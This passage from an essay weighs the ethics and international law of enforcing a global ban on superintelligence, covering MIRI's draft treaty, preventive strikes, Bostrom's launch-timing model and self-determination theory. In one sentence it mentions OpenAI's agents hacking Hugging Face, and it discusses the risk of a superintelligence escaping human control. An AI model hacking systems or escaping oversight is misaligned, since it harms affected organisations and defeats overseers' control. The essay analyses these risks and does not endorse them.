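Both versions limit the computing power used to train AI, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Each party would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit, so the ban would start well below superintelligence. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000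 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Parties would also ban some research, because better algorithms let developers get the same results with fewer chips.

Under the website's version, a state that stayed outside would face a stricter regime than the members:

| | Member state | State outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Owning large clusters of AI chips | Allowed under monitoring | Not allowed |
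| Buying AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Buying other advanced chips | Unrestricted between members | Only with the treaty agency's authorisation |
| Training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned, with possible exceptions | No route to permission |
| Complaining about an attack on its facilities | May start a formal dispute | No right to start one |

The row on other advanced chips could matter most to ordinary people. The definition covers chips made with 28-nanometre or newer processes, including the main processors of recent phones and laptops. The treaty agency could authorise sales of these chips freely, but a country that rejected the treaty would still depend on that agency for basic electronics.

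The MIRI Technical Governance Team, writing on the forum LessWrong, describes further ways to pressure states that don't join. Members would ban imports of AI services developed in those states and restrict supplies for their AI industries. Researchers who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest. The team expects these measures to become more effective over time because existing chips wear out and only a few companies can make new ones. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips.

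States that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and have part of their costs paid by richer ones. This resembles the compensation that Nozick's epileptic should receive, except that countries would have to give up their objection to get it. The coalition could reply that it can't safely give powerful computers to a country that refuses inspection, but it could still offer that country medicines or money.

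### Protective actions

Both versions call force and sabotage against a builder "protective actions". A member state could take them if it had credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, was working towards superintelligence or about to start. They include cyberattacks, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

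An attacker would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, either at the outset or as soon as security permitted. It could not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for changing the government. It would have to minimise harm to civilians, though only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". In return, the other members would agree not to treat a measured action as aggression or retaliate against it.

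The treaty's executive council reviews each action, but the text does not require it to do so beforehand, so a member would not need permission to attack. A member that suspected another of cheating could start a dispute, and the accused state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is quick enough for members to wait for a ruling before they use force, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

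The website's version adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, which makes mistakes more likely. An outside country that trained a large model to forecast floods could therefore appear to be building superintelligence. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous. That caution may be reasonable when a member's project only needs a permit, but it is a weak basis for bombing a building.

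A state could leave the treaty with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over its large computing clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Whether treaty law can bind a state that never joined is a separate question.

Scher and colleagues accept military action because they want a deterrent that works even on leaders who wrongly believe superintelligence would benefit them. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence too dangerous to risk a similar failure. The book's website goes further, arguing that if any cause could justify limited military action, or even war if the other side escalates, saving the human race should. It also calls for the coalition to announce its intentions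 clearly, so that no government starts building in the mistaken belief that nobody would respond.

### Sabotage without a treaty

States might attack each other's AI projects even if no treaty authorised it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that a state about to dominate others through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, which could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argued that fear of sabotage would deter states from racing ahead.

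The prediction may be correct, but it doesn't show that the saboteur has a right to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to fear a rival's success as well as its failure. A government might therefore destroy a foreign project while continuing its own, to avoid falling behind. Mill's principle would not support that, because the government would be imposing the same danger it claimed to prevent. Members of the MIRI coalition would have to stop first, so they could at least claim to follow the rule they enforced on others.

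### Whether it is too early for a ban

Some AI researchers think a ban would be premature because superintelligence is still far away. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that before urgently working out how to control AI much smarter than people, we need the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That comparison is harder to accept now that OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face. But a milder form of his objection still holds, because a system that can hack a company may be far from one that nobody could stop.

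Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous, and that waiting makes control harder. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it.

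This is a good argument for tracking chips early but a poor one for using force early. If nobody can tell how close a project is to superintelligence, the coalition would be attacking it for passing a limit, without knowing whether it was close to causing harm. Mill's worry about prevention applies here, since much of modern computing could look like a step towards superintelligence.

### Whether training a model is an attack

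Self-defence usually means resisting someone who is trying to hurt you. A company that trains a model is not attacking anyone, and its government may sincerely expect the whole world to benefit. On this understanding of self-defence, a strike on the company's data centre would be the first attack.

But people may sometimes defend themselves against someone who means no harm. If a laboratory grew smallpox in open dishes, its neighbours would be justified in breaking in and shutting it down, even if the scientists were trying to develop a vaccine, because the danger is serious and the neighbours have no gentler way to stop it.

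Nozick offers a more precise test in a later chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, in his discussion of pre-emptive attack. He thinks we may not prohibit an act merely because it could make someone more able to decide to do wrong later, unless the act is already part of a plan to do wrong. A country that builds up its army might never decide to invade anyone, so a neighbour may not attack it just for growing stronger.

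The test gives different results for two dangers of superintelligence. If the builder might use it to conquer other countries, the harm depends on a further decision to attack, and Nozick would not permit a strike without evidence that the builder plans to do so. But if the builder might lose control of it, the harm could follow without anyone making another wrong decision. The case for force is therefore stronger against a careless builder than against a careful one with a powerful army.

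### Preventive war

International law is much less permissive than these moral arguments. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other unless the Security Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence, and Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers also accept a response to an attack that is about to happen. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who argued after British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline* in 1837 that the need for self-defence had to be instant and overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

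Using force while a threat is still developing is preventive war, which most states and international lawyers consider unlawful. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to stop it from contributing to a nuclear weapon, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

The MIRI draft nevertheless relies on Article 51, saying that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions" because of the scale and speed of the threat. But the draft would let a member act when a state was about to start work on superintelligence, possibly years before anyone was in danger. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it.

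A defender of enforcement can reply that Webster's test suits armies, which people can see gathering at a border. If a superintelligence escaped control, resistance might already be useless by the time the threat became obvious. On this view, it would make more sense to ask whether this is the last chance to prevent the harm than whether the harm is close. That standard is dangerous because governments can easily persuade themselves that their last chance has come. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to deal with weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

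The Security Council offers a more lawful route. It can authorise force against a threat to international peace without waiting for an armed attack, and the draft mentions an appeal to the Council as one step before protective actions. If the United States and China led the coalition, neither would likely veto action against a state outside it. But any of the five permanent members could still veto action against itself or an ally, so this route would work best against weak countries with few allies.

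### A war to prevent a catastrophe

Force might also cause the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent. If the builder had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start a nuclear war. If the strike carried a 5 per cent chance of a war that killed two billion people, the expected toll would be 100 million deaths. If leaving the project alone carried a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 80 million, and the strike would be the worse choice. At a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the expected toll of leaving it alone would be 800 million, and the strike would look much better.

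These figures are invented, and they favour the strike by assuming that it would end the danger. A government that survived might rebuild underground and take fewer precautions in its hurry. The MIRI team recognises that a state may rush if it thinks it can finish before others stop it, and that coalition members may then abandon the treaty and join the race. On the other hand, the figures leave out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out.

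A more practical reply is that a working treaty should rarely require strikes on nuclear powers, because with the United States and China as founding members, few other countries could build superintelligence without the coalition's chips. This is convincing as long as both founders stay in. If one left, the threat of force would be least credible against the state most able to build superintelligence, and the treaty would bind small countries more tightly than the most dangerous one.

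### The coalition as judge in its own cause

A coalition that enforced the ban would also decide whether its own attacks were justified. Its members might have other reasons to attack, since denying computers to foreign rivals would protect the members' own companies and armies. If the United States or China bombed another country by mistake, the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose probably could not condemn the attack without the attacker's agreement.

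The website's version is better in this respect. Its council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for states elected by region. Most decisions need only a majority and no member has a veto, so the council could condemn a great power. Scher and colleagues prefer a smaller group because it can act more quickly and reflects who has power over AI. Their reasoning makes sense for changing a technical limit overnight, but it makes less sense for judging whether an attack was necessary.

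Defenders of the ban can answer that the builder is also a judge in its own case. A government that expects to gain wealth and power from superintelligence has good reason to play down the danger, and if nobody may overrule it, its judgement decides the matter for the whole world. That is a fair reply, but it supports finding a more neutral judge, not giving the coalition that role. Members could, for example, let an outside state respond to the evidence before a panel that included countries from neither side. There might be no time for a hearing in an emergency, but a data centre takes months or years to build.

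## The case for building despite objections

A government accused of building superintelligence could defend the project without denying the danger. Many supporters accept that superintelligence might kill everyone, but they argue that going without it is deadly too, because people die every day of diseases it might cure. They also argue that it could protect humanity from other catastrophes, that a rival will build it if they don't, and that nobody has ever waited for the whole world's consent before building a major technology.

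### The cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction, so his recent defence of building superintelligence carries some weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for severe heart disease, rejecting the common comparison with Russian roulette. The patient could die during the operation, but without it he will probably die within months, and if it succeeds he gains many years of better health.

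The disease in this comparison is ordinary mortality. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. About 620 million people would therefore die during a ten-year ban. That is an upper limit on the deaths the ban would cause, since even a superintelligence would need time to test medicines and get them to patients.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, everyone who might be born later also counts. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, Bostrom had already argued there that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century.

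### The break-even rule

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let L<sub>0</sub> be people's average remaining life expectancy without superintelligence, L<sub>1</sub> their remaining life expectancy if all goes well, and p the probability that it kills everyone at once. Without it, people can expect L<sub>0</sub> more years. With it, they get L<sub>1</sub> years with probability 1 − p and none with probability p, which averages (1 − p) × L<sub>1</sub>. Building raises expected life when

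(1 − p) × L<sub>1</sub> > L<sub>0</sub>, or p < 1 − L<sub>0</sub>/L<sub>1</sub>.

Bostrom sets L<sub>0</sub> at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth and the median age. For L<sub>1</sub> he supposes that new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

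If superintelligence only doubled people's remaining years to 80, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The threshold also depends on how long people would live without superintelligence. If they would have 60 years left with it, the threshold is 50 per cent for a people who would average 30 years without it and 25 per cent for one that would average 45. At a risk of 40 per cent, building would lengthen expected life for the first people and shorten it for the second, even if they agreed on every fact about the technology.

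Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence to be launched earlier, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Although poor countries have younger populations, he expects their people to have fewer years left to live on average. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore tend to mean an earlier launch.

The 97 per cent figure assumes that the thousandth year of a life is worth as much as the coming year. Bostrom observes that most people would refuse a coin toss between death and twice their remaining years, so he also tries a model in which each additional year is worth somewhat less. In a simple version with his middle setting, the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. The threshold for doubling people's years then falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and the threshold for 1,400 years falls from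 97 to 93 per cent.

Discounting makes a much bigger difference. In his middle case, Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year. This lowers the threshold for 1,400 years to about 44 per cent in the simple choice between now and never. The threshold rises to 72 per cent if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good. So a people could accept the framework and still reject a 50 per cent risk, just because it cared less about the distant future.

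### How long to wait

Developers can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model assumes that safety work removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. Meanwhile about 2.5 per cent of the people alive would die each year and miss the benefits. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer reduce the risk by enough to make up for those deaths. In the model, this happens when the risk has fallen to

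p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r),

where m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. A developer who started with a risk of 50 per cent would wait 9.4 years and then launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

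These are some of Bostrom's results, without discounting:

| Share of risk removed each year | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress often favours launching at once, because waiting achieves so little. When progress is 1 per cent a year, it is best in the model to launch as soon as the risk is below 69 per cent. Discounting makes long waits fairly common when progress is slow, although Bostrom describes them as the exception. With his 3 per cent discount rate and progress of 1 per cent a year, the optimal wait is 29 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and 76 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

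His more detailed models assume that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In these models, the best course is usually to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers can also run informative safety tests, they should base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

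Bostrom does not oppose every pause. He worries more about a long pause that governments enforce worldwide, since it could become permanent, tempt some signatories to keep building in secret, or require controls that drift towards totalitarianism. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whose years count

The best launch date depends heavily on whether the model counts future generations. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moved from eight months away to 11 years away. The risk at launch fell from 19 per cent to about 6, and people could still expect 1,008 years of life.

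Some supporters of building think the distant future should not influence the decision much. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues for faster development because of its benefits to billions of people alive today, including better medicine and greater prosperity. He considers the very long-term effects of our actions extremely hard to predict. This is true of most decisions, but not of extinction. Oliver Habryka pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that we know what happens to a country if everyone in it is dead. He also argued that existing people care about humanity's future, so a model that ignores it misrepresents what they want. Bostrom answered that governments in practice come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. He added that he was examining one part of a larger moral view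 and would not endorse that part as the whole truth.

The model also assumes that the benefits reach everyone. Suppose superintelligence gave 1,400 years to a tenth of the world's people and did nothing for the rest. Average life expectancy would rise to 176 years, and the rule would permit a risk of up to 77 per cent. But nine people in ten would bear that risk and gain nothing, so the rule applied to them alone would permit no risk. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves the question outside his paper. A dissenting country that expects to get the cures late, or never, has good reason to refuse even if it accepts all his estimates, and a promise to share will not reassure it much unless it can enforce that promise.

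People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would make it reasonable to wait much longer, perhaps 50 years in one of his examples. He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, but narrower AI systems might help develop them. The more plausible it is that today's patients could be saved without superintelligence, the less reason there is to risk everyone else's lives to build it.

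### One patient and eight billion

A heart patient decides about his own operation. Jan Kulveit, a critic on LessWrong, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's preferences and has a planner decide whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the consequences of each choice is still useful, whoever ought to make it.

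That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means the break-even rule concerns what is prudent for a person, not what one people may do to another. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds, let alone on a whole ward because some of the patients have asked for it.

Bostrom also denied that his simplest model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable. It shows only that life expectancy would rise at any lower risk. The reader who reran the model with future generations in mind pointed to a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the rule would justify killing 96 per cent of people for certain so that the other 4 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that killing people at random may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology progress, and that the outcome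 would be extremely unequal. Both points are plausible, but neither is part of the rule. A developer who launches a system that may kill everyone is also doing more than letting technology progress.

Häggström, who made the taxi comparison, replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*, complaining that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not unanimity.

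The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further than Bostrom in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* and defends imposing the risk. He argues that everyone is going to die anyway, and that the only plausible way to prevent this is to build AI at least as capable as people. Extinction, in his view, would only change when people die. He adds that we all endanger others when we drive to work or pass on the flu, so putting someone's life at risk can't be wrong in itself. He thinks anyone who answers that the risk from AI is much larger has already conceded that only consequences matter.

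That last step does not follow, because McCarthy's right against risk can give way to a large enough good. Someone who accepts that right has to consider the numbers, but need not believe that only the numbers count. The point about reshuffling would also excuse murder, since every murder brings forward a death that would have happened eventually. Decker could answer that a murder victim gains nothing, whereas superintelligence would give people a chance of a far longer life. But then the justification depends on offering people a benefit, and people can normally turn down an offer.

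Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Häggström suspects that average people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years. Neither cites a survey on this. Even if Decker is right about most people, their consent would only be hypothetical.

### Protection from other dangers

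Superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that superintelligence could save humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. Bostrom agrees that it could help countries avoid wars and counter new bioweapons. Unlike the argument from ordinary deaths, this one can take future generations into account, since they too depend on humanity's survival.

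It does not support the same hurry, however. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against the background danger humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. In such a model, waiting makes sense as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than the other dangers add.

Suppose those dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of extinction each year, and a safe superintelligence would end them. Suppose also that the AI risk starts at 20 per cent and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if developers wait more than 22 years, until the AI risk is below 2 per cent. With the same figures for AI, Bostrom calculated that a wait of eight months was best when counting existing people's years of life. A wait of about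 two years would maximise humanity's chance of survival only if the other dangers were ten times as great. Supporters who rely on both arguments therefore have to say which one should determine how long developers wait.

Work towards superintelligence may also increase the dangers that superintelligence is supposed to remove. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) argues that biotechnology is already so threatening that a superintelligence would add less risk than people assume, which might encourage someone to build one. But it also argues that software well below the level of superintelligence will probably help dangerous biotechnology spread. Bostrom also worries that systems close to human level could make bioweapons easier to produce or set off a major war.

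*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses the view that people need only make sure a superintelligence does what they intend, and can then leave their other problems to it. But a superintelligence cannot help with problems that arrive before it does. Many of the other dangers also have remedies that do not require a superintelligence. A people worried about engineered pathogens might prefer tighter control of the laboratories that make DNA to order, which would not expose anyone to a new risk of extinction.

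### If a rival will build it anyway

The three co-founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that AI agents able to replace human workers will inevitably arrive because they will be so useful (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it. A developer of superintelligence could make the same argument and add that an objecting people gains nothing if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on.

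The argument works only under fairly demanding conditions. A careful developer's project might carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a rival's 20 per cent. If the careful developer finishes first and thereby stops the rival, the world is safer. But if both finish and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the careful developer had stayed out. And if the rival is building only because it fears losing the race, both might stop together. Developers also have a motive to believe that their own project is the careful one.

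In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to the Mechanize founders that people can influence which technologies come first. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that prominent debates about AI's future mostly reflect subjective, philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time. If so, a claim of inevitability is a weak reason for exposing people to a danger they have rejected.

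Bostrom also allows that the race could be paused. He thinks the leading developers are only months apart, which leaves little room for one to pause alone. But closely matched American and Chinese projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. A government that rejects global limits, as the United States did at the UN, and then cites the race as its reason for building is relying on a danger it has helped to create.

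Even if someone else would otherwise build superintelligence, that excuses a developer less than it seems to. A man who buys a stolen painting can't defend himself by saying that another buyer was waiting. He has a better defence if the other buyer meant to burn it, but he still has to return the painting to its owner. Similarly, a developer who builds only to keep someone worse from building first would owe the dissenting peoples a real say in what happens next, including how fast to proceed and who may use the system.

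### Technologies that nobody voted on

Nobody asked the world's permission before introducing steam engines, antibiotics or the internet. If every people could have vetoed industrialisation in 1800, it might never have happened, and most of us would be much poorer and die younger. Supporters of building can fairly ask why superintelligence should meet a standard that would have blocked so much progress.

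The history is broadly right, but some of the people in it have good grounds for complaint. The people of Tuvalu, a low-lying island country in the Pacific, never agreed to the burning of coal elsewhere that is now raising the sea around them. They have also gained from modern medicine and transport, but this does not show that other countries were entitled to decide for them. That powerful countries have long gotten away with ignoring objectors is little evidence that they have a right to do so.

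The people who built the first railways also had no reason to think that a locomotive might kill everyone on Earth. The first nuclear test is a closer precedent, since some of the physicists involved had worried that it might. Its organisers kept it secret from nearly everyone it might have killed, and few people would now recommend making such decisions that way.

The argument succeeds against a rule that every people must agree to every important technology. It has much less force against a veto confined to catastrophic risks, which would not have blocked steam engines or antibiotics. A supporter of building could also replace the demand for unanimity with Häggström's solid majority, but would then have to stop if most of the world opposed building.

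## The case from self-determination

A worldwide majority vote would give a decision about superintelligence wider support, but a small people could still object that the rest of the world has no right to vote on its future. This objection appeals to self-determination, which is both a moral idea and a right in international law. Self-determination is less decisive than it seems, partly because peoples on both sides of the argument can claim it.

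### The right in law

The 1945 Charter of the United Nations lists friendly relations based on the "equal rights and self-determination of peoples" among the organisation's purposes. In 1966, the United Nations gave the right more content in two human rights covenants that share an identical Article 1. It says that all peoples "freely determine their political status" and "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". They may also dispose freely of their natural wealth, and nobody may deprive them of their means of subsistence.

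The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic, social and cultural rights. Because the article appears in both, each government has accepted it. Neither the Charter nor the covenants define "a people". Governments readily agree that colonies had a right to become independent, but most deny that part of an existing state may use the same right to break away.

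The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) ties self-determination more closely to economic progress. Under the Declaration, every person and all peoples have a right to take part in, contribute to and enjoy development. States may set their own development policies, and they have a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles. The General Assembly adopted it by 146 votes to 1, with the United States against and eight states abstaining, according to Subedi's commentary, also titled *Declaration on the Right to Development*. Subedi adds that the Declaration is not legally binding and that governments and scholars still disagree about what it requires.

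### A right that both sides can claim

Suppose a country with very few doctors wants a superintelligence to diagnose patients and design cheap drugs. Its government can cite the right to pursue development freely and argue that a ban is one of the obstacles to development that states have a duty to remove.

Another country may want to prevent foreigners from controlling its future. Its government can cite the same Article 1, because a people whose economy and security depend on a superintelligence in California or Beijing hardly determines its own political status. If the superintelligence escaped control and killed everyone, no people would be left to pursue the development that the article also protects.

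The legal texts give each of them only limited support. A freedom to pursue development does not oblige anyone else to supply the means. A coalition's refusal to export chips would therefore be easier to reconcile with Article 1 than its destruction of another country's computers. The country with few doctors could claim more under the 1986 Declaration, but it could not enforce the claim.

Supporters of a ban can also cite the Declaration. Under Article 7, states should work towards disarmament under international control and use the resources this frees for development, especially in developing countries. Similarly, a coalition could spend the money it saved by forgoing giant training runs on medicine for poorer countries.

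### When being left alone gives no answer

People who invoke self-determination often mean that outsiders should leave a people alone. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005), in *Self-determination as non-domination*, calls this the non-interference model, in which a self-determining group controls a sphere where nobody else has authority. China's argument that each country may choose its own AI fits this model, and so does the United States' refusal to accept global supervision.

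The model works well for many questions about AI. If Kenya lets schools use chatbots and Denmark does not, neither has to give way. With superintelligence it breaks down as follows:

1. Each people may decide matters within its own sphere, and outsiders must not interfere.
2. People A decides to build a superintelligence. The laboratory, the engineers and the power station are all on A's territory, so the decision seems to fall within A's sphere.
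3. People B decides that its population will not live with the danger from a superintelligence. The lives at stake are B's own, so this decision seems to fall within B's sphere.
4. If A builds, B's decision has no effect. If B's decision takes effect, A cannot build.
5. A and B therefore accuse each other of interfering, and a rule against interference cannot show which of them is right.

The rule works only if it is already settled which people decides what. It can't resolve a decision that peoples share, just as two households with one thermostat can't choose a temperature by agreeing to leave each other alone.

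A defender of the builder could reply that only crossing a border counts as interference. This rule is clear, but under it a country could poison the air its neighbours breathe without interfering with them. Counting every effect abroad as interference would be too broad, since almost any large economic decision affects somebody in another country.

Young's main objection is that a strong country can leave a weak one formally alone and still set the conditions under which it has to act. She thinks the United States arguably sets such conditions for Mexico, although it seldom interferes in Mexico's internal affairs.

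Many countries are in a similar position with AI. *Sovereign AI* (2025), a study of national control over the technology, describes India's strategy as managed interdependence. India keeps sensitive infrastructure at home and promotes its own languages, but it relies on global supply chains for semiconductors. If India, with more than 1.4 billion people, cannot make AI a purely domestic matter, being left alone would help Malawi even less.

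### Freedom from another's power

Young prefers a different account, which she had also set out in her 2001 essay "Two Concepts of Self-Determination". She holds that a people is self-determining when no one else has arbitrary power over it. The idea comes from republican political theory, in which a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master answers to nobody and could turn cruel at any time. Likewise, a people can lack self-determination even if a stronger people treats it well.

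Outsiders should still normally stay out of a people's affairs, but peoples who believe another people's plans will harm them may claim a right to negotiate over those plans. Young wants peoples who share an environment to set up common institutions in which each has equal status. These institutions would hear such claims and decide on joint action. They may override one people's independence to stop it from dominating others or its own members. Weak peoples should also receive enough support to negotiate properly.

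Young was writing mainly about peoples who live side by side, such as Israelis and Palestinians, who share scarce water and a regional economy. She offered an ideal but did not design institutions for such peoples, let alone for the whole world. Still, she argued for shared rule because some peoples cannot avoid affecting one another, and superintelligence would make this true of all peoples.

A right to negotiate is weaker than a veto, because a people could get a full hearing, lose the decision and still have to live with it. This makes Young's position closer to ordinary democracy than to the medical rule of consent. Talks about superintelligence might well fail, and she leaves open how the common institution should decide if they do.

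Some peoples may not want any common institution. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism*, a critique of Young, calls her rejection of nationalism untenable because her support for group autonomy seems to lead towards nationalism. A small people may reasonably trust its own borders more than a council where it has one voice among two hundred.

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies the same idea of freedom to the whole world. He wants no other state, international agency or multinational corporation to dominate a people. Superintelligence could involve all three, since a company might train the model, its government might protect the project, and an international agency might enforce a ban.

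Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people can claim this protection. Gädeke (2016), in *The Domination of States*, answers that whoever dominates an unrepresentative state also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how they will govern themselves. The disagreement matters when a dictator refuses to join a ban. On Pettit's view, the coalition could more easily justify overriding the refusal. Gädeke would object that the coalition was also taking power over the dictator's subjects, who had no say in the refusal and would have none in the coalition's decisions.

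### What a builder would owe

A government that can build superintelligence at will already has power over every other people, even if it never does. A promise of restraint does not remove that power, because the government could break the promise. Other peoples would need some control over the decision, for example through a body that could examine the plans, hear objections and order the project to stop. When Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council in September 2026, governments could respond, but no country gained the power to stop a training run.

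Even if the project succeeded and the builder controlled the superintelligence, everyone else would depend on the builder's goodwill. Rost notes that if the superintelligence itself governed, even kindly, it would still dominate its citizens by Pettit's definition unless they could effectively contest its decisions. Pettit requires citizens to share control equally over those in power, which would be hard to achieve if the ruler far outperformed them.

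Non-domination therefore counts against some outcomes that would count as good under Bostrom's break-even rule, such as a world where everyone lives for a thousand years in comfort under a ruler they cannot remove. A person with six months to live might find this priority strange and prefer the benevolent ruler. The best reply is that his choice would impose that ruler on everyone else as well.

### What an enforcing coalition would owe

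Coercion need not be domination if the people subject to it share control over it, as voters do over the police in a working democracy. An enforced ban on superintelligence could meet this condition, but the drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do not, because they give states outside the coalition no share in control. The coalition would have the same kind of unchecked power over outsiders that it wanted to deny to builders of superintelligence.

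It could give up some of that power by granting outside states a hearing before a neutral panel and a vote on the conditions for ending the ban. This would slow enforcement, and some of those states would use the hearing to delay it further.

Young's duty to negotiate also applies to states building superintelligence, so a state that refuses to discuss its project with anyone cannot fairly object that the others went ahead without it. But Young wants the peoples who could harm one another to decide together when to intervene, so neither a council of only the United States and China nor a single state acting out of fear could make that decision for them.

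Even a well-designed agency would be dangerous. One strong enough to stop the United States or China from building superintelligence could threaten anyone, while a weaker one would mostly restrain small countries.

### Rules that equal peoples could accept

In *The Law of Peoples*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) followed Immanuel Kant in expecting a world government to become either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil wars. Rawls looked instead for rules that self-governing peoples could accept as equals.

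He imagines representatives of each people choosing the rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how large, rich or powerful their own people is. He argues they would agree that peoples are free, independent and equal, and are parties to the agreements that bind them. Under the rules they would choose, peoples must keep their treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, and fight only in self-defence and within the rules of war. Peoples must also honour human rights, and help any people whose conditions prevent it from having a just or decent society.

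Rawls holds that no people has a right to self-determination "at the expense of subjugating another people". His example is the American South, which seceded to keep slavery. A government that built superintelligence to rule over others would break this rule. The rule applies less clearly to a government that built it to cure disease but endangered other peoples in doing so, since it would not be trying to subjugate anyone.

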